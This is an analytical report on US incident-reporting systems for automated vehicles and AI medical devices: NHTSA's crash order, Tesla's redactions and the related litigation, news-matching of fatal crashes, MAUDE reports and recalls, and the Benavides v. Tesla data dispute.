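| Death, trip to hospital, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | No report | Monthly report |
| Smaller property damage only | No report | Monthly report if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

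Before the 2025 amendment loosened the rules, companies had 24 hours to report serious crashes, and robotaxi operators had to report any physical contact, however slight. Driver assistance crashes had to be reported if a vehicle needed towing, and some coverage in 2026 still describes the order that way. Consumer Reports, the consumer testing organization, criticized the removal of the towing criterion, arguing that the regulator should be strengthening the program. Under the current rule, a company does not have to report a crash in which a car using driver assistance steers into a ditch and has to be towed, if no air bag deployed and nobody went to hospital.

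Counts from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable. The narrower rule should have reduced the number of driver assistance reports, but the number from Tesla kept rising. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026, the most for any month, and four of them were fatal. More driving with the systems switched on could explain the increase, but the order doesn't require companies to report mileage.

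A company's reporting deadline starts when it has notice of a crash. A news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not checked the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies can report only the crashes they hear about, and Tesla probably learns of crashes that another carmaker would miss because its cars send data back to the company.

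The published data also need cleaning before anyone can count crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), began with 1,692 reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. These described only 977 separate incidents, because companies had filed updates as new reports and two companies had often reported the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did for Cruise's crashes. The researchers then removed about a quarter of the incidents because they happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. NHTSA has also acknowledged that companies sometimes classified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

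Despite these faults, the order has no substitute. In its comment on NHTSA's plan to continue the program, IIHS (2026) called the order the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind.

### California's crash form

A company testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision on a public road that causes injury, death or property damage of any amount. It must send the report, a form known as OL 316, to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and a representative must sign it under penalty of perjury. The rule excludes driver assistance that needs constant human attention, so Tesla does not have to file an OL 316 when a privately owned car crashes on Autopilot.

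Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, analyzed 970 of these reports, dated from October 2014 to March 2026. They gave each PDF to a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with 25 questions about the vehicles, the location, the movements before the crash and the damage. The model had to answer "NA" if its confidence was below 50%. The largest group was rear-end crashes in which the self-driving car had stopped (266, or 27.4%). Another 180 crashes involved vehicles crossing paths at intersections, and 156 involved lane changes or merging.

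The reports nearly always made the general scenario clear but were much less clear about how the two road users had interacted. Alam and colleagues gave them an average score of 0.97 for coarse context and 0.48 for fine context. Some of the detail may be missing because the model was told to abstain when unsure, but the form itself consists largely of checkboxes and a short account by the company. That is enough to establish that a van hit a stopped robotaxi from behind, but maybe not whether the robotaxi had braked for no good reason.

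That question matters for the largest group of crashes. A car that stops where nobody expects it to can make a crash more likely, even though the driver who hits it is normally at fault. Answering the question would require video or sensor data, which the company holds.

The form's low threshold also makes raw totals misleading. Teoh and colleagues note that drivers typically have to report a crash to police only if it causes at least $1,000 of damage, and many don't report crashes even when required. An earlier study they cite found that police received no report of more than half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries.

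Teoh and colleagues read the companies' accounts of crashes in the federal data, which at that time also included very minor contacts. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 crashes that remained after data cleaning. The judgment is subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

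### Redaction and the law behind it

This kind of analysis depends on reading the company's narrative of the crash, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative secret as confidential business information. They can ask the same for the version of the automation system and for whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions the system was built for. Everything else on the form becomes public.

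To claim that a field is confidential, the company ticks a box beside it and sends NHTSA's lawyers a letter of justification, along with complete and redacted copies of the report. In the narrative, it must bracket the specific words it wants to hide. NHTSA asks for narrow claims and does not promise to grant them. The agency sees the full text, so redaction hides information only from the public.

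Tesla has blacked out the narrative in 99.9% of its reports on driver assistance crashes, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all such reports, with nearly 4,000 crashes. Electrek accepts that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with these systems than other carmakers' customers do, so the total alone doesn't show that Tesla's software is worse.

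The legal basis for withholding the text is FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on food stamp payments to individual grocery stores. Under the ruling, commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

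Citing *Argus Leader*, NHTSA tells companies in its order that it intends to publish their answers to most of the form and "is providing no assurance to you to the contrary". In a letter asking for confidential treatment, Tesla argued that NHTSA had given at least some assurances because it had "a long history of categorically treating this kind of information as confidential". If that argument works, each confidentiality request NHTSA grants makes the next one harder to refuse.

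The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 for fuller crash data, including the software versions. Tesla asked the judge to keep them secret. It argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, causing "financial and economic harm", The Drive reported. It also said rivals might work out how many crashes involved each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. In the opinion column *Tesla tries to bury the truth about autopilot crashes*, Fix repeats the objection that any Tesla owner can look up the version running in their own car.

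That objection is limited, because an owner can't see which versions were running in other people's crashes. But Tesla also seems to overstate the harm. A competitor who knew the number of crashes on each version would still not know how many miles people had driven on it, and so could not calculate how well it performs. Reporters wouldn't know the mileage either, but they could check whether a particular type of crash continued after Tesla released an update meant to prevent it.

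The court ruled mostly for Tesla and NHTSA. It found that the hardware and software versions and the narratives qualify as confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. It could not conclude that NHTSA had shown such harm for the operational design domain field, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Harm probably still mattered, despite *Argus Leader*, because FOIA's 2016 foreseeable-harm rule also applies.

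The field that the Post has the best claim to obtain would show whether a car was operating where Tesla had designed the system to work, but it would not explain what the car did there.

### Matching redacted reports to local news

Electrek got around some of the redactions by looking for the same crashes in local news. Tesla's reports still give the city, month, time, vehicle model, type of road and speed before the crash, which is often enough to find a match. The news coverage may include the police account that the federal data lack.

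*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* (Lambert, 2026) draws on a report in NHTSA's data. Tesla reported that a 2025 Model 3 with a private driver crashed at 104 mph on a street in Clute, Texas, in May 2026 and that someone died. Tesla marked the driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged", which Lambert takes to mean that Tesla confirmed this from data the car had sent. Tesla blacked out the narrative, the software version and the design domain field. Without the version, readers cannot tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD.

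The first step is to convert the time, because Tesla's reports use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead of Texas in May. An entry of 20:30 would mean 3:30 in the afternoon in Texas, and a search for an evening crash would miss it.

Electrek then compares the result with the time police gave and checks that the city, model and fatal outcome match. Local outlets had reported that on the afternoon of May 20 a Tesla left Brazoswood Drive, broke through a park fence, hit an empty swimming pool complex and caught fire, killing its 23-year-old driver. Police initially thought he had had a medical episode. Electrek found that neither the police nor the press had mentioned driver assistance or given a speed.

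The next check is whether any other crash that month fits the same details. A small city is unlikely to have two fatal crashes involving the same model in one month. The check is harder in a large city, and it can fail if local reporters never name the make. In Moraine, Ohio, news outlets described the vehicle that killed a motorcyclist only as "a sedan", although Electrek matched the crash to a Tesla Model X.

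Electrek files public records requests with the police, asking among other things whether investigators received the car's raw data or only Tesla's interpretation of it. If they relied on Tesla's interpretation, their report is less independent than it looks.

Electrek had matched nine fatal crashes by October 15, 2026. On November 18, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation had identified three more. The total would be twelve if none of those three were already on Electrek's list.

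One of the nine gives some reason to trust the method. Electrek had noticed news reports of a fatal Tesla crash in Vineland, New Jersey, and flagged it as missing from the federal data. The crash then appeared in NHTSA's next release, with the system marked as engaged. Readers can also check the matches, since both the federal data and the local news reports are public. This matters because Electrek is not neutral and has said that Tesla should stop redacting its narratives and software versions and that NHTSA should stop accepting the redactions.

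A correct match shows that Tesla reported the system as engaged shortly before the crash, not that the system caused the crash. At 104 mph a car covers almost nine-tenths of a mile in 30 seconds, so the driver in Clute could have taken over well before leaving the road and the crash would still meet NHTSA's definition. He might also have fallen ill, as police suspected, or pressed the accelerator. Electrek acknowledges that the data do not show what role the system played.

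In Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential road and killed a 76-year-old woman inside her home. Electrek's *Tesla admits FSD was on in fatal Texas crash* (2026) reports that Tesla confirmed FSD had been engaged but said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, taking the car to 73 mph. Tesla based this explanation on its own data. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, are both examining the crash. Fortune (2026) reported that it is one of 46 special investigations NHTSA has opened over the past decade into Tesla crashes involving systems like FSD.

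The matches are more useful for finding patterns that deserve investigation. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a live highway lane, killing a 43-year-old man. Troopers could not explain why the car had stopped. Weeks later, a driver died in much the same way in another stationary Model 3 in Mesa, Arizona. Tesla had reported that the system was engaged at 0 mph in both crashes. In each case, the software may have stopped the car without good reason, or because the driver had stopped responding. Tesla holds video of the Mesa crash. Investigators can demand such evidence, and so can plaintiffs in discovery, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

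The matched crashes were all fatal, and they happened in places where the local press reported enough detail to match them and no similar crash caused confusion. Because they do not represent all Tesla crashes, they cannot show how often driver assistance fails or how often police overlook it.

### What Tesla's robotaxi narratives revealed

Tesla also redacted every narrative about its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which it launched in 2025. Other robotaxi operators, including Waymo and Zoox, published theirs. In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of its reports with the text restored. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the details of all 17 crashes, which occurred between July 2025 and March 2026. Each car had a safety monitor on board. Sorting the narratives by who or what hit what gives this picture:

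| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0–6 mph |
| The automated system hit a fixed object or parked vehicle | 6 | 1–18 mph |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 8–9 mph |
| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 | 27 mph |

In six of the first eight crashes, the Tesla was stationary. An SUV hit one from behind at low speed at a red light, a pedicab clipped another's mirror, and a city bus sideswiped a third while turning. In the crash with the most serious injury of the 17, an SUV hit a Tesla that was moving forward at 2 mph while giving way to traffic. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical care.

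The six collisions with objects are better evidence about the software. The cars hit a metal chain across a parking lot entrance, a trailer hitch sticking into a street, an electrical pole, the side of a parked tow truck, and curbs twice. One of the curb collisions followed a puncture. All six caused only property damage, but a system that misses a chain or a pole at low speed may have trouble detecting small obstacles in general. Electrek draws a similar conclusion.

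Without the narratives, it would have been almost impossible to tell that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025 a robotaxi would not move forward, so its safety monitor asked for help, and a remote operator drove it over a curb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a stopped car into a construction barricade. Tesla's reports listed the automated system as engaged in both cases. A reader with only the coded fields would have concluded that the software drove the cars into objects, when its actual failure was getting stuck.

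Electrek had criticized the redactions for months, but concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. That is true, at 11 of 17, if the two remote-control crashes and the one involving the dog are counted as not its fault. The redactions had therefore hidden information that partly favored Tesla. But the narratives are Tesla's own descriptions, and nobody outside the company has published video to confirm them.

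Tesla has published at least one robotaxi narrative since then. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* contains Tesla's account of a September 2026 incident in Dallas, in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger claimed to have sought medical care. Tesla's driver assistance narratives remain redacted, and they cover far more crashes, including the fatal ones.

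### One crash every 57,000 miles

Before Tesla released the narratives, reporters could do little more than estimate crash rates from mileage. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin by mid-January 2026. The fleet had covered about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November and an estimated 800,000 by the fourteenth crash, or one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety report, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often.

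Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. If crashes happen independently, 14 crashes would be consistent with a long-run rate between about one per 34,000 miles and one per 105,000. The two figures also count different events, which is a bigger problem. Tesla must tell NHTSA when a pedicab clips a car's mirror, because the order covers any contact with a cyclist. Few drivers would report that to anyone, and it is unlikely to appear in statistics on human drivers.

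If the 22% from the IIHS study also applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would have led an ordinary driver to call the police, or one every 260,000 miles, and the fourfold gap would disappear. But this calculation probably excludes too many crashes. The 22% comes from other companies' cars, under the older rule that made those companies report almost any contact, so a higher share of Tesla's crashes may have been serious enough for a driver to call the police.

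In six of the 14 crashes, someone else hit the Tesla. Without those six, the rate falls to one per 100,000 miles. But the human average also includes drivers whom someone else hit, so excluding such crashes only for the robotaxis would bias the comparison in their favor.

The mileage is also uncertain. "Paid miles" may exclude driving without a passenger, yet at least two of the crashes happened with no passenger in the car. If those miles were excluded, the true distance was longer and the crash rate lower. The safety monitors may have prevented some crashes, which would make the software look better than it is. Human drivers cover many of their miles on highways, where minor collisions are rarer than on city streets. Gioino also used a different human benchmark, one crash every 500,000 miles, and found that the robotaxis crashed about eight times as often, double the result with the first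 benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping only the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to police, and comparing them with police-reported crashes in the same cities and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's driverless cars had a 68% lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. The researchers could do this only for Waymo, because it publishes both its mileage and its crash narratives. No national rule requires companies to publish mileage, and until May 2026 Tesla's redactions would have ruled out the same study of its robotaxis. The researchers also warn that they cannot keep reading every narrative by hand as fleets grow.

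### Incidents that never reach the regulator

The order covers crashes, so near misses between robotaxis and pedestrians do not appear in NHTSA's crash data. Pedestrians can send the agency a complaint, but in 2023 the complaint form made this almost impossible. For *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*, 404 Media used public records requests to obtain emails from the office of San Francisco's mayor. In one, Julia Friedlander, who managed automated driving policy at the city's transportation agency, explained that the form required a vehicle identification number. This number is generally printed inside a car's door frame, where someone in a crosswalk cannot read it.

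NHTSA told the city that it was working on a fix. Meanwhile, it would accept complaints through a form for other equipment, such as bike racks and windshield wipers, where the number was optional. A pedestrian would have had no reason to look there. The remaining option was a telephone hotline.

The effect was visible in October 2023, when NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's robotaxis behaved around pedestrians. Two of its four incidents came from videos on Reddit. In one of them, a Cruise car accelerated into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing. NHTSA wrote that the total number of relevant incidents was "unknown". The missing complaints would have been especially valuable because the public order relies on companies to describe their own crashes, and a witness can contradict them.

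NHTSA's four incidents included another collision in which a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, who needed medical attention. San Francisco was responsible for the streets, but its officials did not know the details of the collision because the public version of the company's report was redacted.

The agencies eventually shared information about the October 2 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that Cruise had not disclosed it when they met the day after the crash. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the department the full video.

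## Injury and malfunction reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relies on a reporting system that developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. The system is much older than the crash order NHTSA wrote with automated driving in mind. Its reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). These reports matter more for AI devices because so few of the devices have been through trials with patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices on the FDA's AI list to a registered prospective trial.

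### How a report reaches MAUDE

If a heart monitor fails to sound an alarm and a hospital patient is seriously injured, the hospital must tell the manufacturer. If the patient dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. The manufacturer has 30 days from learning of the event to report it to the FDA, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Reporting is voluntary for doctors, patients and relatives.

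Manufacturers have some control over which events are reported. The FDA does not require a report if the manufacturer determines that its device did not cause or contribute to the harm, according to KFF Health News' *Patients Facing Death Are Opting for a Lifesaving Heart Device*.

The form records the device's brand and model, the date, the harm to the patient and whether the event was a death, injury or malfunction. The person filing the report picks standard codes for the problem and describes it in a narrative. Before publishing the report, the FDA removes trade secrets, the reporter's identity and the hospital's name. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists no field for whether the device uses AI or which software version it was running.

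The FDA warns against using MAUDE to calculate event rates, track changes over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database does not record how often people use each device. One incident can also produce several reports. A report does not establish that the device caused the harm, and FDA rules do not treat it as an admission that the device did.

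Many reports are also late. A study of about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 found that manufacturers had filed 71% on time and 9.1% more than 180 days after learning of the event, according to MedTech Dive. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

Some reports cover many events at once. For decades the FDA let certain companies send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, and in 2017 alone they reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way, out of public view, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The FDA announced the end of that program in 2019. But it kept allowing summary reports under exemptions it never made public, according to *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), which describes a study in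 *The BMJ*. In 11% of the summary reports the researchers examined, the company wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, so a count based on those statements would miss nearly 12,000 events.

The FDA planned to move device reports to a new system by the end of May 2026. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old one in July. A new search tool could make reports easier to find, but it will not add facts that the form does not cover.

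### The Reuters count

MAUDE does not label AI devices, so counting reports about them has to start from a list of those devices. Reuters did this for an investigation published in February 2026 and reproduced in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Its reporters matched the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices to reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. They found at least 1,401 reports, of which at least 115, or about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

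One of the 1,401 reports concerns Sonio Detect, which labels parts of the fetus in ultrasound images. It states that the "ai algorithm is faulty" and that it associates structures with the wrong body parts. The report mentions no harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, told Reuters that the report "does not indicate any safety issue".

The total of 1,401 leaves out any AI device missing from the FDA's list, which the agency calls incomplete. The threshold for inclusion is also unclear, and Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, doubted that some of the devices they checked belonged on the list. A report about a listed device may have nothing to do with its AI. If a scanner uses AI to sharpen images and its table jams, the report counts. A report from before the manufacturer added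 AI might also count if the product kept its name.

The 115 reports are better evidence of software problems, but they can include an ordinary display bug and omit a wrong diagnosis if the reporter never suspected the software. A keyword search can also pick up reports that mention a problem only to rule it out.

Reading the reports does not always show whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices and judged 108 (25%) potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. The true share could be as high as 60%, or well under 25% if many of the 108 had other causes. A sound model can also give a wrong answer when it is given poor data, such as a bad image. An earlier analysis of 266 reports, described in Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical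 devices raise safety concerns*, found that 82% involved problems in acquiring the data that the AI needed, while 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms.

### Faults that the form cannot capture

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor from DarioHealth, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). The paper attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four most reported product categories in its own table add up to only 82%. The products with the most reports aren't necessarily the most dangerous, because they may have more users or manufacturers that report problems more diligently.

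The reports were also less complete than those on other devices. 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of device reports in general. Some were misclassified. The dataset contained two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but the family did not blame the device in either report. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer, HeartFlow, reported an injury and then traced the error to a human analyst.

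Babic and colleagues' most important objection is that some AI faults do not show up in any single case. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. Nobody can see this without putting the 100 results together, and MAUDE's form is designed for one event at a time. The same goes for a model that becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change, or that works worse for one ethnic group. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless instead of reporting it.

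Finding such faults requires the device's outputs and the eventual diagnoses for a large group of patients. Hospitals and manufacturers may hold these data, but the reporting rules do not make anyone compile them.

### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

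TruDi had then been on the market for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. They describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened because the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, another patient had a puncture at the base of the skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

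Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in roughly four years). This ninefold rise is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that surgery with TruDi became more dangerous. If hospitals used the system in 1,000 operations a year before the change and 9,000 a year afterwards, the number of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Neither MAUDE nor the Reuters article gives the number of operations.

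Lawsuits could also have raised the count, by alerting the manufacturer to injuries it had not known about or by making surgeons more willing to report. Publicity can have a similar effect, though the Reuters story appeared too late to explain the rise. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent in 2024, and a new owner may apply the reporting rules differently. Some of the 100 reports may be duplicates.

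MAUDE could help test some of these explanations. It has separate fields for the date of the event, the date the manufacturer learned of it and the source of that information. A researcher could remove duplicates and reports that came from lawsuits, group the rest by date of event and see whether the rise remains.

To find out whether the error rate rose, investigators would also need the number of operations each month under each software version. If hospitals installed the update at different times, comparing each hospital's error rate before and after would account for many differences between hospitals and surgeons. Even a higher rate would not show that the AI was at fault, since an update can change other things. The system presumably had to track instruments before it had any AI, so a wrong position could come from the tracking hardware or from a poor match between the scan and the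 patient's head. Investigators would need the system's logs from each operation, including a record of whether the AI features were in use.

Usage data do exist for some devices. According to KFF Health News, more than 4,500 reports list the HeartMate 3, a heart pump that does not rely on AI, as a possible cause of or contributor to a patient's death, and the manufacturer found no problem with the device or its use in nearly 90% of them. A proprietary registry tracks how many patients receive such pumps and how many die, which is enough to calculate a death rate. But patients deciding whether to have the pump could not look up how individual hospitals performed.

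Two of the patients in the TruDi reports, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas. Ralph had surgery in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Both allege that TruDi's AI contributed to the artery injuries that led to their strokes. Fernihough also claims that Acclarent wanted AI "as a marketing tool" and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, partly because protective orders cover the surgeon's records in Ralph's case and supporting material in Fernihough's. The same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations, so these two cases alone are not enough to separate the effects of the device from those of the surgery.

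Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries. Integra is right that the reports cannot prove a cause, but its description leaves out that most of the injury reports include an allegation of a specific fault in the system. An allegation that recurs across several operations is a good reason to examine the logs.

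### Medtronic's heart monitors

A dispute over Medtronic's LINQ monitors shows how hard it is to establish whether a device failed at all. Doctors implant these monitors under the skin to detect abnormal heart rhythms, and Medtronic uses AI to filter out false alerts. The filter could also discard real alerts, and Medtronic acknowledges in its product literature that the AI can misclassify true abnormal rhythms or pauses.

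Reuters found at least 16 reports claiming that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses, none of which mentioned an injury. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one event. It said some of the others came from data display problems unrelated to the AI. The company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

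Medtronic may be right about all 16, but outsiders cannot check. Independent cardiologists could settle much of the dispute by comparing the original heart recordings with the alerts that doctors received. Whether the display or the AI was at fault matters to engineers trying to fix the product, but either fault can leave a doctor unaware of a patient's abnormal rhythm.

### Recalls

A recall is firmer evidence of a defect than a MAUDE report, because it means a company has acted on a problem with its product. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, counting each recall once for every device it covered. Companies attributed 109 of the 182 to diagnostic or measurement errors.

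Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all devices cleared through the same route. This comparison measures how early recalls came, not how many devices were recalled, although Reuters described it as twice the recall rate. The high share also partly reflects the devices' age, since many were new and a device cleared in 2023 had not had time for a recall in its third year. The study's survival analysis, which allows for this, still suggests that first recalls come early. It estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that.

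Among recalled devices, those with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about two for the others. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA's clearance process may overlook early failures of AI. This is plausible, but many of the recalls may have had little to do with AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists recalls over a faulty locking mechanism and over lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were purely software. Recall data can also understate AI faults, since a developer may correct a model through a software update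 without labeling the update a recall.

Recalls can be used to test MAUDE's coverage. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 29 had no matching MAUDE report. Lin and colleagues, who matched devices by FDA authorization number instead of by name, found no report for 26 of 40 recalled devices. The matching may have missed some reports, and a company can discover a defect before it affects a patient. Even so, a search of MAUDE for troubled AI devices would have missed about two-thirds of the recalled devices in each study.

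## What lawsuits have forced companies and agencies to hand over

The logs that might show whether TruDi misled a surgeon are privately held, and the FDA doesn't request them on any form. A plaintiff can obtain such material through discovery, but only if the plaintiff knows what to ask for and the defendant searches properly. The five cases below show what the legal process can reveal, but they are not typical, because most suits end before outsiders see much evidence.

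### Benavides v. Tesla: the car's own data

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted that he had looked away, but nobody outside Tesla knew what Autopilot had detected or how it had responded.

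The car had recorded this. After the crash, it packed camera video and other data into a single file, which Tesla calls a collision snapshot, and uploaded it to the company's servers. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla's system then sent back a confirmation, and the car "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the data can stay on the chip until something else overwrites them.

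The Florida Highway Patrol tried to get the data within weeks. Its investigator, Corporal David Riso, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and should write a letter instead, then told him what to put in it. Tesla gave him call logs and the owner's manual but not the snapshot, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts. In June 2019 Riso took two computers from the wrecked car to a Tesla service center, where a technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding contrary evidence.

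The plaintiffs asked for the snapshot for years, and Tesla said it did not have it. By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without it. That summer they recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker working with the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer might install updates that overwrote the deleted file. He worked from a complete copy of the computer's contents. In October 2024, he found within minutes data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

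The plaintiffs could now name the file they wanted. Electrek reports that Tesla produced it in May 2025, together with server logs, when it faced a hearing on sanctions. But the Post cites testimony from a Tesla engineer that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in the central database. Both accounts could be right if Tesla had stored a second copy elsewhere, but neither mentions one.

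Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," he told the jury. He added that the file helped Tesla's defense, so the company had no reason to hide it. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it. She may have taken a harsher view after the trial. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

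Both sides used the recovered data. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, while planning a path straight through the SUV. At 62 mph, it would have reached them about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds later. Smith argued that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. This is consistent with the detection distances, since an attentive driver could probably have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road from farther away.

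The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had failed to warn McGee, so they did not need to show that he was blameless. Their forensic engineer, Alan Moore, found that the car's map data marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, but Autopilot had stayed on. He also found no record of an alert telling McGee to take over. A police officer at the scene could not have learned about the map restriction or the lack of a recorded alert.

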